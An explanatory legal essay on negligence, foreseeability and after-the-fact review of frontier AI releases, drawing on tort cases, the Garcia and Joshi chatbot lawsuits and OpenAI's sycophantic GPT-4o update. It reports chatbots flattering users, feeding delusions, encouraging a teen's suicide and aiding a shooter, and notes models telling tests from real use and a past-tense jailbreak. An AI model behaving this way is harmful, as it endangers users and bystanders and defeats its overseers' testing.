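# How courts and regulators review frontier AI releases whose harms could not be foreseen

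## What does it mean to review an AI release after the fact?

Review after the fact, which lawyers call ex post review, means judging a decision after its effects have begun to appear. Courts and regulators have long judged drug makers, car makers and hospitals this way, and they have now begun to judge companies that release frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. These models write prose and software, answer questions on almost any subject and, increasingly, carry out tasks on a computer with little supervision. A developer can be sure that a great many people will use its model, but mostly cannot predict how it will affect any one of them.

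In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the Yale law professor Ramakrishnan calls American regulation of AI before release "anemic". In Ramakrishnan's view, AI is for now regulated mainly through tort law, which lets people sue over injuries that others have caused them. American courts have begun hearing the first large batch of such suits about general-purpose models, including claims that a chatbot contributed to a user's suicide.

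### What a developer decides

A deployment decision is a developer's choice about whether to release, update, keep available or withdraw a model, and on what conditions. The conditions matter as much as the release. The *International AI Safety Report*, a research survey by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), distinguishes a model from the system around it. GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat window, web access and filters. A developer can change either the model or the filters without changing the other.

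How much a developer can still do after release depends on the form the release took. Most frontier releases are closed. Users reach the model through a website or a programming interface, and the developer keeps it on servers it controls, so it can watch for suspicious use, check ages, shut out a user or correct the model's behaviour. In an open release, the developer publishes the model's weights, the numbers set in training. Anyone can then download, copy and alter them, and the developer cannot undo the release. Structured access, which gives different groups different degrees of access, and staged release, which widens access over time, fall between the two. Ramakrishnan gives the example of critical infrastructure operators who receive a model early, so that they can find and repair weaknesses in their software before attackers have the same tool. Developers also use models inside their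 own firms, where a model can cause harm before any customer has seen it.

Updates are deployment decisions too, and a harm that nobody could have expected on launch day may be quite easy to expect after a month of complaints. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a case from April 2025 in which several such decisions followed within days. The company began sending out an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, on a Thursday and finished on the Friday. By Sunday staff could see that the model had become sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive acts. That night the company changed the model's standing instructions, and on Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about a day. A reviewer would find at least four decisions in those five days (to launch the update, to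 keep it running over the weekend, to patch it and to withdraw it), and the company knew more at each one than at the one before.

### Why tests before release cannot list the harms

Developers test their models before release. OpenAI, for example, described four kinds of check: automated tests on sets of questions, hands-on sessions with experienced staff, safety evaluations, and a trial with a small number of users. In April 2025 the automated tests generally looked good and the trial users seemed to like the new version, though some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off. No test in the release process measured sycophancy, and the safety evaluations that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users, so the company released it.

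Test scores predict a model's real behaviour poorly. Bengio and colleagues report an experiment in which researchers trained language models to sound warm. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as giving unsafe medical advice or endorsing false beliefs, yet they scored about as well as before on standard benchmarks. Users could get round safety training with a change as small as putting a harmful request in the past tense. Models have also become better at distinguishing tests from real use, which makes test results weaker evidence of how they will behave in real use.

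The breadth of a model's uses also makes its harms hard to foresee. Ramakrishnan points out that the maker of a model that only diagnoses disease has one field of use to think about, while the maker of a general-purpose model faces a vast range of uses, misuses and later modifications. Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, concludes that even sophisticated risk assessment cannot reliably anticipate harms that arise only once people use a system in the world. That seems right about specific effects on individuals, but it goes too far about kinds of harm, at least as a general excuse. For example, OpenAI's staff had been discussing the risks of sycophancy for some time before the April update, but had not yet built a test for it into the release process.

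Ex ante control consists of rules, tests or approvals that apply before a release, while review after the fact starts from what happened. A single statute can provide for both, as in California and New York, which now require frontier developers to have a safety framework and to report incidents. Regulation does not settle what happens to injury claims. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) examines what the tort system can contribute both before regulation exists and once it is in place.

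### Three forms of review

The most familiar form of review after the fact is a court trying an injured person's claim. Suppose a cleaner asks a chatbot whether two products are safe to mix, is wrongly told that they are, and damages her lungs by mixing them. She sues the developer. The court hears evidence about her, the conversation and the developer's choices, and decides whether the developer owes her money. Its judgment binds only her and the developer, but other developers will read it.

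A regulator can investigate without waiting for a lawsuit. Suppose a consumer authority receives 300 complaints about a homework assistant that has been encouraging teenagers to skip meals since an update in March. Officials obtain the company's test results and a sample of conversations. They conclude that the company overlooked early warnings and order it to bring back the older version for users under eighteen. No single teenager has to prove an injury, because the officials are looking at a pattern.

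The company then challenges the order in court, arguing that the officials misread the complaint figures. The judges review the regulator's decision, checking whether the law gave the officials the power they used, whether they heard the company's side, and whether the evidence could support their conclusions. Parents might have brought the same kind of challenge if the regulator had refused to act.

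The cleaner's trial and the order against the homework company are both examples of adjudication, which means deciding a dispute about particular parties using evidence about them. Rule-making means setting general requirements for a class of future cases, such as a test on eating disorders that every assistant sold to schools must pass. Many regulators do both. Courts mostly adjudicate, though the reasons they give in one case guide later cases.

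### What the developer had to do, and how closely a reviewer looks

These cases involve two kinds of standard that people often confuse. A standard of conduct governs how the developer should behave, while a standard of review governs how closely a reviewing body examines a decision that somebody else has already made.

The usual standard of conduct in injury claims is reasonable care, and negligence is liability for harm caused by failing to take it. The injured person has to show that the developer ran a risk that a sensible precaution would have reduced. Strict liability requires no proof of carelessness. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil gives the example of a neighbour whose pet tiger bites off someone's hand. The neighbour is liable, however careful they were. According to Ramakrishnan, ordinary negligence is the only form of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers under current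 American law.

Standards of review apply at a different stage. The Ninth Circuit's *Standards of Review*, an outline published by a large American federal appeals court, explains how much weight judges give to a decision by a lower court, a jury or an agency. In the homework case, the company might have a duty to take reasonable care of its young users, and the officials might decide that it did not. The judges may then ask only whether a reasonable official could have reached that view on the evidence. They can therefore uphold the order even if some of them think the company was careful. They can also strike it down because the officials skipped a hearing, which would not show that the company's assistant was safe.

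Much of the vocabulary comes from company law, where it is contested. Eisenberg (1993), in *The Divergence of Standards of Conduct and Standards of Review*, examined why the standard courts use to judge company directors (the standard of review) differs from the standard directors are supposed to meet (the standard of conduct). Delaware's Court of Chancery, which hears many of the leading American company cases, adopted the distinction in its 2013 *Trados* decision, extracted in Open Casebook's *Fiduciary Duties of Directors*. The court held that the standard of review is always more forgiving of directors than the standard of conduct. By default, judges let a business decision stand if it was rational, even if they would have chosen differently. The law professor Lyman Johnson disagrees in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Three Fiduciaries of Delaware Corporate Law* (2020). He argues that a director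 who breaches the duty of care loses the protection of this lenient test, so the two standards are the same for that duty. Stein (2024), in *Judicial Review in Public and Private Governance*, finds the use of standards of review incoherent in both company law and the law on government agencies.

When a stranger sues a developer for an injury, the court or jury applies the standard of conduct directly, not a more lenient test. It asks whether the developer owed that person a duty of care and whether it fell short. Deference, meaning acceptance of a decision that the reviewer might not have made, arises in an ordinary injury case mainly on appeal, when the appeal court defers to the jury or the trial judge.

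### Four meanings of "unforeseeable"

Developers who say they could not have foreseen a harm may mean several things, some of which are much better excuses than others. In one hypothetical case, a man believes his neighbours are poisoning him, and for three weeks a chatbot agrees with him. One night he flees by car, runs a red light and hits a cyclist.

Nobody at the developer could have identified the cyclist in advance, just as a car maker cannot identify the people whom faulty brakes will injure. This is true of nearly every accident, so the inability to predict who will be hurt is of very little help in judging whether a release was reasonable.

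Staff may foresee a danger but not the causal path from it to the injury. For example, they may have worried that a flattering chatbot would deepen a user's delusion, and even that he would hurt himself, without ever thinking of an injury involving a car and a red light.

Whether a type of harm was foreseeable depends largely on how it is described. The same incident can be called "bodily injury to somebody near a deluded user", which is easy to anticipate, or "a road accident", which is hard to connect with a chatbot at all. Courts have had to develop tests for choosing between such descriptions. The excuse that a harm was unforeseeable is most persuasive when nobody would have thought of even the broad description.

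Finally, a developer can know exactly what might go wrong but have no idea how probable it is, whether it will happen to one user in a thousand or one in a billion. In the sycophancy episode, according to OpenAI, the kind of behaviour was familiar, but the company was surprised that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, may have combined to produce so much of it.

Probability also behaves oddly at scale. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* put the number of people using ChatGPT each week, in spring 2025, at 500 million. Suppose that a chatbot with that many users leads one in a million of them, over a year, into a serious injury that would not otherwise have happened. (The rate is invented.) The expected number of injuries is

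500,000,000 × 1/1,000,000 = 500.

If the cases are independent, the yearly total will almost certainly fall between about 430 and 570, and the chance of no injuries is negligible. A user picked at random on the day of release has a 99.9999 per cent chance of escaping injury. So the developer could predict the total to within about 15 per cent without knowing which users would be injured.

By the same arithmetic, a trial would almost certainly miss the problem. If 10,000 people tried the chatbot for a year before release, there would be a 99 per cent chance that none of them came to harm. The developer would need about three million testers to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing even one case.

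Real rates are uncertain, and because users share a model, one bad update can raise everybody's risk on the same day. This makes the total number of injuries harder to predict, but it casts much less doubt on the conclusion that there will be some. Even at a rate a hundred times lower, one in 100 million, the expected number is still five, and the chance of none is under 1 per cent. American tort law already recognises this sort of knowledge about a crowd. Ramakrishnan quotes a passage from the Restatement, an influential summary of that law, which treats it as somewhat foreseeable that "some number of persons who purchase cars will drive them irresponsibly". That does not by itself make the seller liable, and the same passage includes a warning against sending every such claim to a jury.

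A developer can also learn more about a particular user over time. The one-in-a-million figure applies to someone the developer knows nothing about. It no longer applies to the man in the example after three weeks of messages about poison, and if the model runs on the developer's own servers, those messages have passed through them.

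## When is a harm too unforeseeable for a negligence claim?

A developer with hundreds of millions of users can be nearly sure that its model will contribute to somebody's injury. But a negligence claim concerns one injury to one person, and it can fail if a reasonable developer would not have anticipated that kind of harm. American courts may consider foreseeability three times in a single case, and the answers can differ, partly because a judge decides one and a jury usually decides the other two.

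### Where foreseeability enters the claim

A negligence plaintiff must prove a duty of care, a breach of that duty, factual causation, proximate cause and an injury. In *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, a study of American negligence law and AI agents, Abungu (2026) finds that courts consider foreseeability when they assess duty, breach and proximate cause.

A duty of care is the legal obligation to take reasonable care towards a class of people. Whether the developer owed one is a question of law, so the judge decides it, often before either side has produced much evidence. If the judge holds that nobody could have foreseen harm to people like the plaintiff, the claim ends without reaching a jury, and the plaintiff may never see what the developer's staff wrote to each other before the release.

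Breach means failing to take reasonable care, and a jury usually decides whether it occurred. A developer has no reason to guard against a danger that no reasonable developer would have anticipated, so a finding that the danger was unforeseeable normally means the developer was not careless.

Proximate cause limits liability to harms closely enough connected to the carelessness, so a developer found careless may still owe the plaintiff nothing. The jury usually decides this question too, although a judge can decide it if reasonable jurors could reach only one answer. According to Abungu, a claim may fail on proximate cause because the type of injury was unforeseeable, because it came about through an unexpected chain of events, or because the victim was outside the foreseeable zone of risk.

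Courts have found harms foreseeable even when very odd chains of events led to them. Abungu cites a 1938 New York case in which a taxi crashed into a building and loosened a stone, which fell and killed a bystander while the taxi was being removed. The court held that the death was foreseeable.

States disagree about whether judges should consider foreseeability when deciding if a defendant owed a duty of care. Arizona and Wisconsin have removed it from that decision, as the latest Restatement recommends, on the view that judges misuse it and juries should weigh the facts. Most states still consider it. Abungu relies on a 2011 survey by the law professor Jonathan Cardi, who found that most courts look closely at the particular plaintiff's injury or risk, while a handful consistently ask only whether the defendant created some general range of risk. The same claim could therefore end with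 a judge's ruling in one state and reach a jury in another.

### How the description of the harm decides the case

The leading American case is *Palsgraf v. Long Island Railroad* (1928). Railway guards helped a man onto a moving train and knocked a parcel out of his arms. It contained fireworks, which exploded, and the shock knocked scales onto Helen Palsgraf, who was standing further along the platform. Judge Benjamin Cardozo, writing for the majority of New York's highest court, held that the railway owed her no duty because nothing about the parcel suggested a danger to somebody standing where she was. Judge William Andrews argued in dissent that everyone owes a duty of care to the world at large, and that a jury should decide under proximate cause whether the injury was too remote.

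Many of the people a chatbot might injure are in Palsgraf's position. They have never used it and are hurt by what someone else does after using it.

Under *The Wagon Mound (No. 1)* (1961), a defendant is liable in negligence only for damage of a foreseeable kind. A ship's crew carelessly spilled furnace oil into Sydney Harbour. The oil drifted to a wharf where men were welding, caught fire about two days later and badly damaged the wharf. The trial judge found that the defendants could not reasonably have known that oil of this sort would burn on water, though anyone could have foreseen that it would foul the wharf's slipways. The Privy Council in London, then the final court of appeal for New South Wales, held that the defendants were not liable for the fire. Its decision replaced an older English rule that would have made them liable for every direct consequence of the spill.

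The wharf's owners lost because the court treated damage by fire as a different kind of harm from damage by fouling. They would have won if the court had described the harm as "damage to the wharf".

Two years later the House of Lords chose a broader description of the harm in *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), a Scottish appeal. Post Office workers had left an open manhole unattended under a tent, with paraffin lamps around it. Two boys went in to explore, and a lamp fell down the hole. The paraffin vaporised and exploded, and one of the boys fell in and was severely burned. The judges ruled for the boy because a burn from a paraffin lamp was a foreseeable kind of injury, even though nobody would have expected it to happen through an explosion.

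Judges can disagree about how to describe the foreseeable harm even when they agree on the facts. In *Jolley v Sutton* (2000), a council had left a rotten boat on its land. Two teenagers jacked it up to repair it, and it fell on one of them. The Court of Appeal thought the council could have foreseen a child climbing aboard and falling through the planks, but not this accident. The House of Lords thought it was enough that the council could have foreseen children meddling with the boat and getting hurt. Abungu cites both *Hughes* and *Jolley* as evidence that British courts tend to favour claimants when the harm is personal injury.

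The same choice arises if the cyclist sues the chatbot's developer. The chatbot had agreed with the man who hit her that his neighbours were poisoning him.

Her lawyers will avoid the narrowest description of the harm, that a user fleeing imaginary poisoners drove through a red light into a cyclist, because no developer would have predicted that. Under that description, the developer would probably win on duty in a state where judges examine the particular injury. Elsewhere it would have a good argument on proximate cause.

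A broader description is that a user hurt somebody while acting on a delusion that the chatbot had strengthened. A developer that had already had to withdraw a sycophantic update would struggle to call this unforeseeable. The claim would probably survive the judge's ruling on duty of care. On the reasoning in *Hughes*, the car and the red light are details of how the injury happened. A jury would then decide whether the connection was too remote.

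The broadest description of the harm is that someone was harmed because someone used a chatbot. Every developer can foresee that, so it would be enough for duty if a judge accepted the description. It is unlikely to be enough for proximate cause, because it fits every injury a chatbot could contribute to.

The middle description seems right because it follows from a principle in American law. Under the latest Restatement, a careless person is liable for harms that result from the risks that made the conduct careless. A hunter who hands a child a loaded shotgun is not liable if she drops it and breaks her toe, because the risk that made his conduct careless was that she might shoot somebody. If the developer's fault was releasing a chatbot that encourages delusions, the relevant harms are those that deluded people cause or suffer. The parties can still dispute what the fault was and how wide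 a range of risks it created.

### The *Garcia* order

Sewell Setzer III was fourteen when he downloaded Character.AI, an app for talking to chatbots that play characters, in April 2023. He took his own life in February 2024. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its two founders and Google, and the defendants asked the court to dismiss the case. The U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida ruled on that request in May 2025, in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. At that stage a judge must assume the plaintiff's factual allegations are true, so what follows is Garcia's account, which has not been proved.

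Setzer talked mostly to characters based on *Game of Thrones*, one of which told him that it loved him and asked him to stay faithful to it. Within a couple of months he was addicted to the app. He withdrew to his bedroom, gave up basketball and did worse at school. A therapist who did not know about the app blamed social media for his problems. His parents took away his phone, but five days later he found it and told the character that he could "come home" to it right away. The character urged him to do so, and he killed himself moments later.

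Garcia also alleged that the defendants had reason to expect harm. The founders had worked at Google on LaMDA, an earlier conversational model. In 2021 Google refused their request to release it to the public, citing its safety and fairness policies. Google employees had also warned that users might read too much meaning into a model's words. Character.AI was nevertheless rated for ages twelve and over until August 2024.

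The defendants argued that they owed Setzer no duty because they had no special relationship with him. Florida law does not normally make one person responsible for preventing another's suicide, though someone who takes custody of a person, as a hospital does, can be. Garcia conceded that the defendants never had physical custody of her son but argued that the company's control over the app was enough. The judge noted that she had cited no authority for this.

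The judge found a duty on another ground. In *McCain v. Florida Power* (1992), the Florida Supreme Court held that a duty arises when somebody's activity creates "a generalized and foreseeable risk of harming others". The defendant must have created a broad "zone of risk" and been in a position to control that risk. Garcia had made many allegations that the defendants knew of the app's dangers. The judge held that they had created a foreseeable risk by releasing the app and could control that risk, so they had a duty to reduce it or see that others were protected from it.

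This describes the harm broadly. The judge did not ask whether anyone could have predicted that a boy would fall in love with a fictional queen and die trying to join her. Under *McCain*, courts consider the particular injury mainly when they decide proximate cause.

The requirement of control may matter more for developers that publish their models' weights. Character Technologies ran its own service and could change it at any time, but a developer that has published weights cannot change the copies that others have downloaded, and might argue that it no longer controls the risk. The obvious reply is that it had full control when it decided to publish them.

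The judge dismissed only one of Garcia's claims against the remaining defendants, the one for intentional infliction of emotional distress. Florida courts typically require offensive physical contact for such a claim, and Setzer's conversations all took place on electronic devices. The conduct was also directed at him and not at his mother, who was not present. Her claims for negligence and failure to warn went ahead, as did her product liability claims so far as they concerned the app's design. The judge was not prepared to hold, at that stage, that a chatbot's output is speech protected by the First Amendment.

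The parties settled in January 2026, so no jury considered whether Setzer's death was a foreseeable result of any carelessness, and no appeals court reviewed the judge's reasoning on duty. Other judges can adopt that reasoning if they find it persuasive, but a trial court's order does not bind them. The judge also gave little explanation, moving from the allegations to the duty in a few sentences.

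### When a user commits a crime

Garcia's son used the app himself. A stranger attacked by a user has a harder case, because another person's deliberate choice comes between the chatbot and the injury. Courts often hold that a deliberate crime breaks the chain of causation, unless the risk of such a crime was what made the defendant's conduct careless.

*Joshi v. OpenAI Foundation* (2026) tests when a harm is too unforeseeable for a negligence claim. On 17 April 2025, a gunman killed two people at Florida State University and seriously wounded five others. Vandana Joshi, the widow of one of those killed, filed her complaint in federal court in Florida in May 2026. Cross (2026), in *Survivor of FSU shooting files lawsuit against Open AI*, reported a second suit that August by Reese Gourley, a survivor of the attack.

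According to Joshi's complaint, the gunman, a student at the university, had used ChatGPT for months. He told it that he was lonely, depressed and rejected, and asked about suicide, extremist politics and earlier school shootings. He uploaded photographs of guns, and ChatGPT identified the guns and explained how to use them. It told him roughly how many victims a shooting would need to attract national coverage, and when the student union was busiest. On the day of the attack he asked how the country would react to a shooting at his university. ChatGPT answered and did not refer the conversation to a human reviewer.

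Few of these questions would alarm anybody on their own, since students often want to know when the union is busy. Joshi argues that the conversations, taken together, would have led "any thinking human" to conclude that he was planning an attack. She alleges that OpenAI owed a duty to users and other foreseeable people, and that it took on a special duty to the public by promising to develop AI for the benefit of "all of humanity".

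In September 2026 OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the suit. It argued that it had no way of knowing the gunman's plan and no legal duty to give a warning that might have stopped him (Law360, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). Joshi has since replied that the First Amendment does not protect OpenAI's conduct (Law360, *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*). No ruling on OpenAI's request had come to light by early December 2026.

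OpenAI presents the case as one about a failure to warn. American law rarely requires anyone to protect a stranger from a third person's crime, and the exceptions usually depend on a special relationship. Joshi complains that nobody was alerted, but she also says that ChatGPT made the attack more likely by encouraging the gunman's delusions and giving him practical help. If the judge accepts that OpenAI's own product added to the danger, *McCain* applies, and the question is whether OpenAI created a foreseeable zone of risk. It would then matter much less that the company did not know about this particular plan. The risk that some users will seek help with violence is obvious, and developers train their models to refuse such requests.

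OpenAI has made a similar argument about the February 2026 school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, which killed eight people. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026), which relays a TechCrunch report, describes a request the company filed on 7 December. OpenAI denied that it had the duty a psychotherapist has when a patient seriously threatens an identifiable person. It also said that ChatGPT had refused the attacker's requests more than 1,800 times and recommended professional help more than 500 times.

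Those figures help OpenAI show that it took care. They may also help the plaintiffs argue that the harm was foreseeable, because a system that has refused one user 1,800 times has produced a long record of warning signs. It is still an open question whether a company "knows" what its automated systems have recorded when no employee has read it.

### Should unpredictability count in the developer's favour?

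Several legal scholars have worried that negligence law will fail when AI systems act on their own, because a reasonable person might not be able to foresee harm from a system that even its builders cannot predict. Abungu replies that developers chose to build systems of this kind. Following Andrew Selbst and colleagues, he calls engineers' decisions about what to specify and what to leave out "abstraction choices". Engineers could use simpler models whose workings people can follow, such as decision trees, but they prefer large neural networks because these perform better. They also choose to give a system a goal and let it find its own methods. Abungu concludes that a developer should not escape liability by arguing that a system was unpredictable when the developer's own choices made it so.

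He argues that developers, despite spending heavily on research into how their models work, treat it as secondary to performance and mostly use it to fix problems they have already created. It also does not help developers that the whole industry builds models in the same way, since courts have long held that a common practice can still be careless.

The argument is stronger when applied to a model's release than to its design, and the point about release is enough to support most of what Abungu wants. Nobody knows how to build a decision tree that can do what a frontier model does, so a developer could not have chosen a predictable version of the same product. But it could have released the model to fewer people, given it fewer powers, or waited. A company that sells a product to the public knowing it cannot predict how that product will behave has a weak case for being excused because it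 did not foresee the harm.

Abungu's proposal covers only personal injuries caused by highly autonomous agents, in suits against their developers. Courts would keep the existing law where foreseeability already favours plaintiffs. Where judges now consider the particular injury when deciding whether a duty exists, they would instead treat any personal injury from an agent's misuse, malfunction or misalignment (behaviour that conflicts with human intentions or values) as foreseeable. The rules on breach and proximate cause would stay the same, with juries looking closely at the facts. In states that presume a duty but let policy reasons defeat it, Abungu would allow this only in extraordinary cases, such as those involving national security.

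He gives the example of a hospital whose AI agent wrongly moves a heart patient down the surgery list, and the patient dies. In some states today, the developer could persuade a judge that nobody could have anticipated this particular error, and the family would lose before reaching a jury. Under the proposal, the judge would ask only whether a malfunction or something similar had caused a personal injury. The family would still have to prove that the developer was careless and that the death was closely enough connected to the carelessness.

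According to Abungu, Gabriel Weil and Maarten Herbosch also want courts to read foreseeability broadly. Weil would hold a developer liable if it could reasonably have anticipated the general risk, even if the specific harm was a surprise. He applies this test to proximate cause, and accepts that complicated alignment failures and criminal misuse make foreseeability very uncertain. Herbosch thinks existing law needs refinement rather than an overhaul, because a claim can succeed as long as a reasonable developer or user could have foreseen the category of harm. The two largely agree on the test but differ on how much difficulty it will cause. Abungu disagrees with Weil mainly about where the law most needs to change, since a plaintiff who loses on duty never gets to argue about proximate cause.

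These broad readings can still limit liability. Weil and Herbosch require a general risk or category of harm to be foreseeable, not just some harm. Some harm from a frontier model is always foreseeable, so if that were enough, foreseeability would never defeat a claim. The category excludes a good deal if courts tie it to the developer's particular fault. A company that carelessly released a flattering chatbot would be liable to people whose delusions it fed, but that fault would not make it liable to someone the chatbot misinformed about a drug dose for unrelated reasons.

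The objection is stronger against Abungu's category for duty. Misuse, misalignment and malfunction cover nearly everything that can go wrong with an agent, so a judge who adopted the category would in effect presume that developers owe a duty to anyone their agents injure. That may well be a good rule, and it resembles what some states already do, but foreseeability would then hardly limit duty. The limits would come from the restriction to personal injury and from the jury. Abungu is also rather optimistic about juries. He sees no need to change proximate cause, but a developer that lost on duty could argue again at that stage that the chain of events was too strange for anyone to expect.

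### California's bar on blaming the AI

California has barred one version of the unpredictability argument by statute. Under Assembly Bill 316, in force since January 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly caused harm may not argue in defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

In the hospital example, neither the developer nor the hospital could escape liability by arguing that the agent reordered the list on its own initiative. That argument would probably have failed even before the statute, since an AI system is not a legal person to whom a court could transfer the blame. But under the statute, plaintiffs no longer have to litigate the point.

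The California law does not create a duty of care or make anyone liable without fault. It also expressly allows defendants to present evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of other people. The developer could still argue that no reasonable company would have expected its agent to move a heart patient down the list, and could try to prove it with the same evidence about how the agent reached that decision. Judges will have to distinguish this permitted argument from the forbidden argument that the AI acted by itself.

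## How does a court decide whether a release was careless?

A plaintiff who has established a duty of care must next prove that the developer breached it. Because an injury alone does not prove breach, jurors need to know what the developer's staff had learned by the day of the release decision, what else they could have found out, and how burdensome further precautions would have been.

### What the developer knew or could have found out

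The leading English case on timing is *Roe v Minister of Health* (1954). In 1947, spinal anaesthetic injections paralysed two patients having minor operations at a hospital in Chesterfield. The hospital kept its glass ampoules of anaesthetic in phenol, a disinfectant, and some phenol had seeped in through cracks too fine to see. The profession learned of this danger only in 1951, from a textbook. The Court of Appeal held that the anaesthetist had not been careless. Lord Justice Denning said that judges "must not look at the 1947 accident with 1954 spectacles", but added that a hospital which kept up the practice after the textbook appeared could expect to be found careless.

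A developer can rely on *Roe* only if its ignorance was reasonable. Courts ask what a careful person in its position would have discovered, as well as what its staff actually knew. Nobody expected an anaesthetist to go looking for invisible cracks. By contrast, van der Merwe and colleagues describe a company that releases a powerful model without carefully evaluating how people might misuse it, after which a criminal uses it to write a destructive computer worm. They think the company could be liable. It would not help the company much to say that nobody there knew the model could write worms, since finding out is the purpose of an evaluation. (Product liability law has its own rule for undiscoverable dangers, the development-risk defence.)

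No developer can look for everything, so courts need some way of deciding how much looking is enough.

### Weighing the cost of a test

The best-known method comes from *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), in which a barge broke loose in New York Harbor with nobody aboard and sank. Judge Learned Hand had to decide whether its owner should have kept someone on it during working hours. He proposed comparing the burden of a precaution (B) with the probability of the accident (P) multiplied by the size of the loss (L). Leaving out the precaution is careless if

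B < P × L.

Jurors rarely see the formula, because judges usually tell them to consider what a reasonable person would have done. But the formula is useful for setting out the argument.

Anyone could see that a loose barge was dangerous. A developer often faces a flaw that nobody has identified yet, and the precaution is a test that might find it. Suppose that a test costs $2 million. There is a 5 per cent chance that the model has a serious flaw of the kind the test looks for, the flaw would do $200 million of harm, and the test has a 40 per cent chance of catching it. (All the figures are invented, and fixing the flaw costs nothing.) The expected saving is

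0.05 × 0.40 × $200 million = $4 million.

The test costs $2 million and lowers the expected harm from $10 million to $6 million. Skipping it is therefore careless, even though nobody could have identified the flaw beforehand.

Nobody can measure the chance of a flaw that nobody has described. If that chance is 2 per cent rather than 5, the test saves only $1.6 million and the developer was right to skip it. Small changes to several estimates at once can have the same effect. With a 4 per cent chance of a flaw, a 30 per cent chance of catching it and $150 million of harm, the test saves $1.8 million.

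If the test also wrongly flags one sound model in ten, and each false alarm causes a delay costing $25 million, the cost of testing rises by about $2.4 million. The total is then about $4.4 million, more than the original $4 million saving.

Uncertainty alone does not justify skipping the test. A developer that thinks the chance of a flaw is equally likely to be 1 per cent or 9 per cent should treat it as 5 per cent, and on the original figures the test is still worth running. But the plaintiff has to prove breach, so she will probably lose if the jurors cannot tell whose estimates are more accurate.

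The plaintiff's best strategy is to point to a cheap precaution. A $20,000 test that was just as good at finding the flaw would be worth running even if the chance of a flaw were a little over 1 in 4,000, and few experts would testify that the risk was lower. She would still have to show that the test would have prevented her injury, and a 40 per cent chance of catching the flaw may not be enough.

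### Industry practice and the company's own rules

Jurors can also compare the developer with its competitors. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugs lost their barges in a storm off the New Jersey coast. Their crews would have heard warnings of the weather on a working radio, but few tug owners supplied radios at the time. Hand still held the owners liable, because a whole industry may have "unduly lagged in the adoption of new and available devices".

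A developer cannot defeat a negligence claim just by showing that it followed common industry practice. According to van der Merwe and colleagues, courts generally treat a failure to follow the industry's safety standards and best practices as strong evidence of negligence. Breaking a statute designed to prevent that sort of harm is even stronger evidence, and some courts treat it as conclusive under a rule called negligence per se. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) quotes a motion describing eight of the suits against OpenAI, four of which include claims of this kind. Obeying a regulation usually does not by itself protect a company from liability, unless the legislature has said that it should.

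Industry custom is an unreliable guide to whether a frontier AI release was careless, since only a handful of companies build these models and their practices are new. Van der Merwe and colleagues also worry that one company's irresponsible practices could spread, because its competitors would feel pressure to keep up. If that happened, the custom would get worse, and a court would have to rely on *The T.J. Hooper* to find that following it was careless.

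Bryan Choi and Chinmayi Sharma, whom Ramakrishnan cites, have each suggested holding AI developers to a professional standard of care like the one for doctors, which would give custom more weight. In most American malpractice cases, a doctor who follows the accepted practice of the profession has not been negligent, and the jury may not find the whole profession's practice outdated. Applied to AI, this rule would expose engineers to liability if they fell below the level of their competent colleagues, but it would also let those colleagues set that level. Medicine has licensing boards, long training and many researchers who do not work for the hospital being sued. AI engineering has much less of this, though Sharma would introduce licences for engineers. Until something like that exists, it seems safer to treat custom as evidence and let jurors find that the industry lagged.

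American courts usually let jurors see a company's own safety rules as evidence but do not treat them as the legal standard, partly because doing so would leave a company that wrote demanding rules worse off than one that wrote none. The rules are more useful for showing which dangers the company had considered. Former OpenAI safety researcher Steven Adler told Fortune in April 2025 that the company's Model Spec, its statement of how its models should behave, had "an entire section" on avoiding sycophancy. A company that has written such a section cannot easily argue that it had not thought of the danger.

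### OpenAI's April 2025 update

The GPT-4o update that Adler criticised is a good example, because OpenAI published an account of its own decisions. No court has ruled on them. If someone injured by the update sued, the jurors ought to consider the launch, the monitoring and the withdrawal separately, because the company may have been careless in one and careful in the others.

The problem began in training, where a model learns to increase scores called reward signals. For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believes that this and other changes weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

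The automated tests and the small user trial had favoured the launch. The trial measured users' ratings, their preferences between pairs of answers and how they used the product. These are poor ways to detect flattery, because people often enjoy it. The expert testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy either, and some were more concerned about the model's tone and style. OpenAI considered holding the update back because some of the testers were uneasy, but it decided to trust the trial users. It later described this decision as "the wrong call".

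That admission is weaker evidence of carelessness than it seems, because the company made it after learning how the launch had gone. The testers' complaint was vague and most of the measurements contradicted it, so overruling the testers looks like a mistake that a careful company could make.

OpenAI's lack of a sycophancy test that could stop a launch is harder to excuse. Its own rules discouraged sycophancy, its staff had discussed the risk, and it was already researching emotional reliance. Researchers at Anthropic, a competitor, had published tests for sycophancy in 2023, and adapting one would probably have cost very little compared with training and launching the model. OpenAI's best answer is that the stakes had changed. It said that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than they had a year earlier, and that this use had not been a main focus of its safety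 work. A jury might accept that, but OpenAI was in a better position than anyone else to notice how people were using its product.

OpenAI added sycophancy tests to its launch process afterwards. American rules of evidence generally prevent a plaintiff from using a later improvement to prove earlier carelessness, because companies might otherwise be afraid to make improvements. The plaintiff could use the new tests to show that such testing was feasible, if the company denied that.

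The monitoring looks better. Staff watched usage and feedback over the weekend and caught the problem by Sunday, though a plaintiff's lawyer would want to read Saturday's internal messages to see what they knew before then. But staff had no measure of sycophancy, so they had to rely on less direct signs. The company had also not announced the update, because it expected the change to be subtle, so users had less reason to connect strange answers with a new version.

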